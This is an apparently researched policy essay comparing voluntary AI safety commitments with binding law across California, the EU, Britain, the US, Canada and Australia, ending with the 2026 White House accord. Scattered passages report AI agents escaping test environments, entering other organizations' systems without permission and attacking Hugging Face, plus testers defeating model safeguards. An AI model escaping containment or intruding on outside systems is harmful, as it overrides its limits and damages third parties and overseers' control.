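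Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. His office had been strengthening its own expertise since at least February, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Large developers must send Cal OES, California's emergency services office, summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are exempt from public records law, so officials may know more than they can reveal. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the definition of an incident is so narrow that it may have few to describe.

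OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger security. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established developers from newcomers, but added that the safeguards might also be necessary.

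OpenAI had already paid for much of this monitoring, so a law would impose similar costs on its competitors. DuPont was in a comparable position when governments phased out CFCs. Kimura's worry is reasonable if California extends the rules to small companies, but the current revenue threshold exempts them from most duties.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. It also concludes that the state needs better evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents. One of its 13 authors now works for California's emergency services office. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic, while a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Such moves don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but a state that relies on a few specialists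 can easily lose them to the companies it regulates.

SB 53 could also lose force through federal action, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Within California, SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic AI risk.

### How the EU's code works

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which was written after the act passed. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't must show it another way.

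This is a form of co-regulation, similar to the Dutch privacy codes. Companies can sign one chapter without the others, but they can't accept or reject each measure separately, which avoids part of the problem with the disinformation code. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models. The safety chapter covers those that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

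The European Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, who had helped score companies on their White House commitments, was a vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. Some of the same people thus brought research on voluntary commitments to lawmakers in both Europe and the United States.

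The process was more open than the one that produced the American advertising code in 2000, which consumer groups saw only days before publication. But developers attended their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies an advantage over civil society.

Changes between drafts gave both sides something to object to. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to address. By the third, in March 2025, it had become one of several further risks for them to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

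- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom in deciding which ones matter.

Outside testing caused another dispute. According to CSIS, companies argued that compulsory third-party testing went beyond the act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside testing unless a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. This is still stricter than the laws of California and New York.

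The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the act's duties began. About two dozen companies soon signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

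Mistral signed the code, although it has not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Under the code, a developer of a systemic-risk model must give its framework to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. In 2025, Wiener's office described SB 53's disclosures as more general than Europe's but open to the public. A regulator with the full document can ask better questions, but outside researchers, who have found many of the weaknesses in company frameworks, will see less.

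Signing also gave companies an argument against duplicate rules elsewhere. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) cited its plan to sign the European code and urged California to avoid duplicating such requirements. Harmonized rules can reduce compliance costs, but a company that helped negotiate a code has an interest in other governments accepting it.

### Europe's first enforcement case

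Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine for one violation equals 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

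Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the attack on Hugging Face had given the Commission its first enforcement test. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had entered other organizations' systems during security tests. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information that month. On December 5, Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies a day later, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which counts three victims besides Hugging Face.

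The Commission may not have jurisdiction over this kind of testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, argue that the act's research exemption covers it. The act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", and these tests unintentionally affected real companies. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If the exemption applies, the Commission may not be able to enforce all of these commitments.

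The Commission is in a stronger position than the outsiders who investigated OpenAI at the company's invitation, because a regulator with legal powers could ask about what their investigation left out. Researchers from two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a detailed account of the attack. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

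### What government testers gained from voluntary access

Britain built its testing body without such powers. The AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing models, so other governments and researchers can repeat or adapt its methods.

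In December 2025 the institute published trends from its tests of more than 30 models. At the start of 2024, models completed about 10 percent of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But experts needed only 10 minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Public bodies had little of this knowledge before the institute existed.

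The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with a much smaller budget. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CSIS reports that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find flaws in software.

Access has led to some specific improvements. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. British testers, working partly with non-public versions and internal information, reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

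It is harder to say how much of this capacity came from the companies' promises. Money and recruitment account for much of it, and anyone can test a model after its release. CAISI, for example, could download and evaluate the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models without any company's permission. Early access helps most with examining hidden safeguards and finding problems while a company still has time to fix them.

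Because the institutes lack legal powers, companies decide which models they see, for how long and with how much inside information. Companies can also release a model before the testers have finished, or ignore what the testers find. Third Way, an American policy group, notes that developers work with CAISI on these checks voluntarily. The new state laws in California and New York did little to strengthen the testers' position because they did not make such access compulsory. The British government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

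Tests before release also miss what happens inside a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's own testing. An institute that receives a nearly finished model may have no reason to inspect the systems the company used to develop it. The Commission's AI Office is better placed to require access, and it could use British methods to make up for having less testing experience.

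### Canada and Australia drop the second stage

Two governments planned to follow a voluntary code with a law but did not do so. In September 2023 Canada launched a code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Signatories promised to assess risks, test their systems and tell people when they were dealing with AI. The government presented the code as a bridge to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it had introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill.

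The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended the session, and every unfinished government bill lapsed. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation. The code remained in place without the law it was meant to lead to.

The code probably did not cause the bill to fail. Critics had complained that the bill left its most important definitions to later regulations and that the government had consulted too few people before writing it. Tying the bill to a privacy reform slowed it further. The code may have made the delay easier to tolerate, but the end of the session is enough to explain why the bill failed.

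Australia came closer to a staged regime. On September 5, 2024, it published a voluntary standard with ten guardrails, including risk management, testing and human oversight. The same day, it proposed making guardrails compulsory for high-risk uses and for the most capable general-purpose models. Nine of the ten were essentially the same in both documents. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people affected, while the tenth compulsory one was to prove compliance. A company that adopted the standard would therefore have done most of the preparation for the proposed rules.

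Australia never enacted the proposed law. Ed Husic, the minister behind it, lost his post after the 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on compulsory guardrails until officials had checked existing law for gaps. In October the government replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with guidance built around six practices, and in December it decided in its National AI Plan to rely mainly on existing laws.

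Companies that had prepared early gained no legal advantage from doing so, which may make firms less willing to believe the next warning that binding rules are coming. The main arguments for dropping the guardrails concerned productivity and the strength of existing law, so there is little sign that ministers dropped them because of the voluntary standard. But the standard did give ministers something to offer in place of legislation.

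Both countries kept part of the public capacity they had planned. Canada opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced one a year later. The institutes could exist without the abandoned legislation, but the binding rules could not. Because neither parliament had passed those rules, a new minister could drop them without repealing anything. The EU had written its duties and their enforcement date into law before companies signed the code, so abandoning them would have required winning a vote.

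## Is the 2026 White House accord a step toward law or a substitute for it?

Canada and Australia each planned to follow a voluntary code with a law, then dropped the plan. The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, came with no such plan. On the same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have given a public board access to new AI models before their release. The bill was already in trouble, so the timing does not show that the accord replaced it.

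### What the companies agreed to

The document has two names. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI, but the text itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail, asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

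1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as it should, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
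4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

The accord's wording on hacking follows several admissions by the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models escaped their test environments.

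The third layer is the most substantial. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory audits from their AI bills before they became law, so the six companies have promised something that neither state requires. The promise also goes further than the 2023 commitments, under which companies had outsiders test their models but not their own controls.

However, the auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed, which supports Wheeler's objection that the companies can define their own oversight. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar gap, since its standard set no emissions level. Under the accord, each company also chooses its auditor, and the findings go to its own board. The accord does not require anyone to publish the findings or show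 them to a public body, and it sets no deadline or penalty.

The second and fourth layers could still do some good. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal safety team could take such warnings to independent directors. But the public would learn whether the directors had listened only if the company disclosed it or there was another leak.

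### Could anyone enforce it?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission.

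The omission matters because the FTC has the most experience holding companies to voluntary promises. A promise to bring in an outside auditor is also much easier to check than a promise to consider a pause. If a company signed the accord and never brought in an auditor, the FTC could try to treat this as deception, provided its leaders wanted to bring the case.

California might also be able to enforce the accord. If a company wrote the four layers into its safety framework, the state could hold the company to them under SB 53. The accord does not include a request for companies to do this.

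Private lawsuits are another possibility. A class action over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents already alleges that the company violated a California law on computer access and fraud. The accord could also affect negligence cases, where courts consider common industry practice. If most leading developers have their controls audited, a developer that doesn't may find it harder to argue that it was careful.

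### The bill that Cruz blocked

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate that day to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have had to implement safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if one posed an imminent threat to national security.

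In most respects this was stronger than the state laws, which give officials reports but no right to examine a model. The ordinary deadline for reporting incidents was looser, at 30 days compared with California's 15.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws.

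### Did the accord stop the bill?

The best evidence that the accord reduced the pressure for a law comes from the House of Representatives. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican who had attended the White House lunch with the executives, did not commit to any legislation. He instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. Citing a pledge while declining to legislate is one of the signs of delay set out earlier. But Johnson also gave other reasons, telling reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report and that consensus was "elusive".

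The timing is evidence against a large effect. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president who opposed regulation. The next day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that a law was very unlikely to pass before the November elections. Early on September 29, hours before the executives met Trump, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on a separate bill that Cruz had been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Both senators told the reporters that no committee would act on it before the election.

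The reasons Roll Call reports for Cruz's objection do not include the accord. The next day he also blocked an AI bill that had little to do with the accord. It came from another Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

A smaller effect is still possible, since senators may have expected the White House meeting to produce some kind of agreement. But one determined opponent would probably have blocked Warner's request on any other day too.

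Lyon's account of American climate policy in the 1990s fits these events better than the forestalling model, in which companies act to avoid a law. In both cases, a voluntary program followed political resistance to something stronger. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry leaders warning with increasing urgency while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Opponents of the next AI bill can now offer the accord as an alternative.

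### The government's own review of new models

The accord gives the government no role in checking models, but an executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 does, through a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the change "a full circle". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the new order's goals still include reducing burdensome regulation.

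Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order envisions government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

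In early August the leading companies met officials at the White House to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting produced a new voluntary framework, but that the government kept it private, which annoyed smaller AI labs. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

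| | September accord | June order and framework | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | None | Voluntary by its own terms | Enforceable standards |
| **Who checks** | Company staff, an outside auditor and the company's board | The federal government | A board in the Commerce Department |
| **Government access before release** | None | Up to 30 days | At least 45 days |
| **Incident reports to government** | Not required | Framework not public | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security |

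The June framework is more likely than the accord to build public capacity, because it lets officials examine models and learn from them. That experience would be useful if Congress later created something like Warner's board. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a test for dangerous abilities could help someone misuse a model. There is less reason to hide the procedure itself, because outsiders then can't judge whether officials treat companies equally, and other testers can't adopt methods they haven't seen.

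The withdrawal of Anthropic's models gave other companies a strong reason to cooperate, but it is a poor substitute for a backstop. The European car makers eventually had a specific law to plan for, but a developer that doesn't know what will make the government intervene can only try to stay on good terms with officials. The largest companies, which were at the August meeting, can do that more easily than a small lab.

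### What a binding law might contain

Senate negotiators were considering a tougher law before the accord. Their draft would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

This offers each side something it wants, since companies would face one set of rules and the federal government would gain real power over releases. But Congress might weaken that power during negotiations and keep the override of state laws, which could leave the country with less protection than California, New York and Illinois already provide. The 1965 cigarette law combined a weak rule with an override in this way. Cruz insists on dealing with state laws, so any bill he supports will probably include preemption.

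Other Republicans have different priorities. On the day of the accord, Josh Hawley of Missouri cited national security in calling for compulsory testing of models before release, and said he planned a bill on AI companies' liability. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

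Amodei, who signed the accord, has since proposed a law that would demand much more. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

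### Which proposal looks more like capture?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This is the older form of the accusation, that rules keep competitors out. A company as large as Anthropic could easily pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a newcomer might struggle to. A revenue threshold like California's would remove much of that problem.

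The waiting period is harder to explain as a way to exclude competitors, because it would mainly burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The accusation is also premature by Carpenter and Moss's test. Congress has not adopted the plan, so there is no policy shift to examine, and Sacks would have to show that such a shift would leave the public worse off.

The same test applies to the accord, which Sacks welcomed as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The relevant accusation would be corrosive capture. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to codify "these steps". If Congress did so, it could pass a law whose standards the industry had largely written. But Trump already opposed new AI rules, so it would be hard to prove that the companies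 had weakened federal policy.

### A start, or the whole answer?

Supporters of the accord disagree about what should follow. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it "a start". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also described the White House meeting as a way to begin. He suggested working out which rules the industry could impose on itself, perhaps with certification similar to international standards for quality management. State legislatures could then use the result as guidance. His suggestion is close to Gordon's argument that voluntary practice can prepare the way for law.

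The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, is more interested in self-regulation for its own sake. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard, but acknowledges that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Cato has a point that companies can begin audits without waiting for Congress. But the accord would be a better test of self-regulation if outsiders could see the results.

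Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of their share price. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But Basu also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

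Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after the accord was signed. Industry leaders were already preparing for this in early October, despite their warm welcome at the White House, according to Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*. Warner had promised to keep pushing his bill after the election. Trump can still veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The companies that called the accord a start will probably have to decide in 2027 which bill to support and whether a public body should see the audits they have promised.
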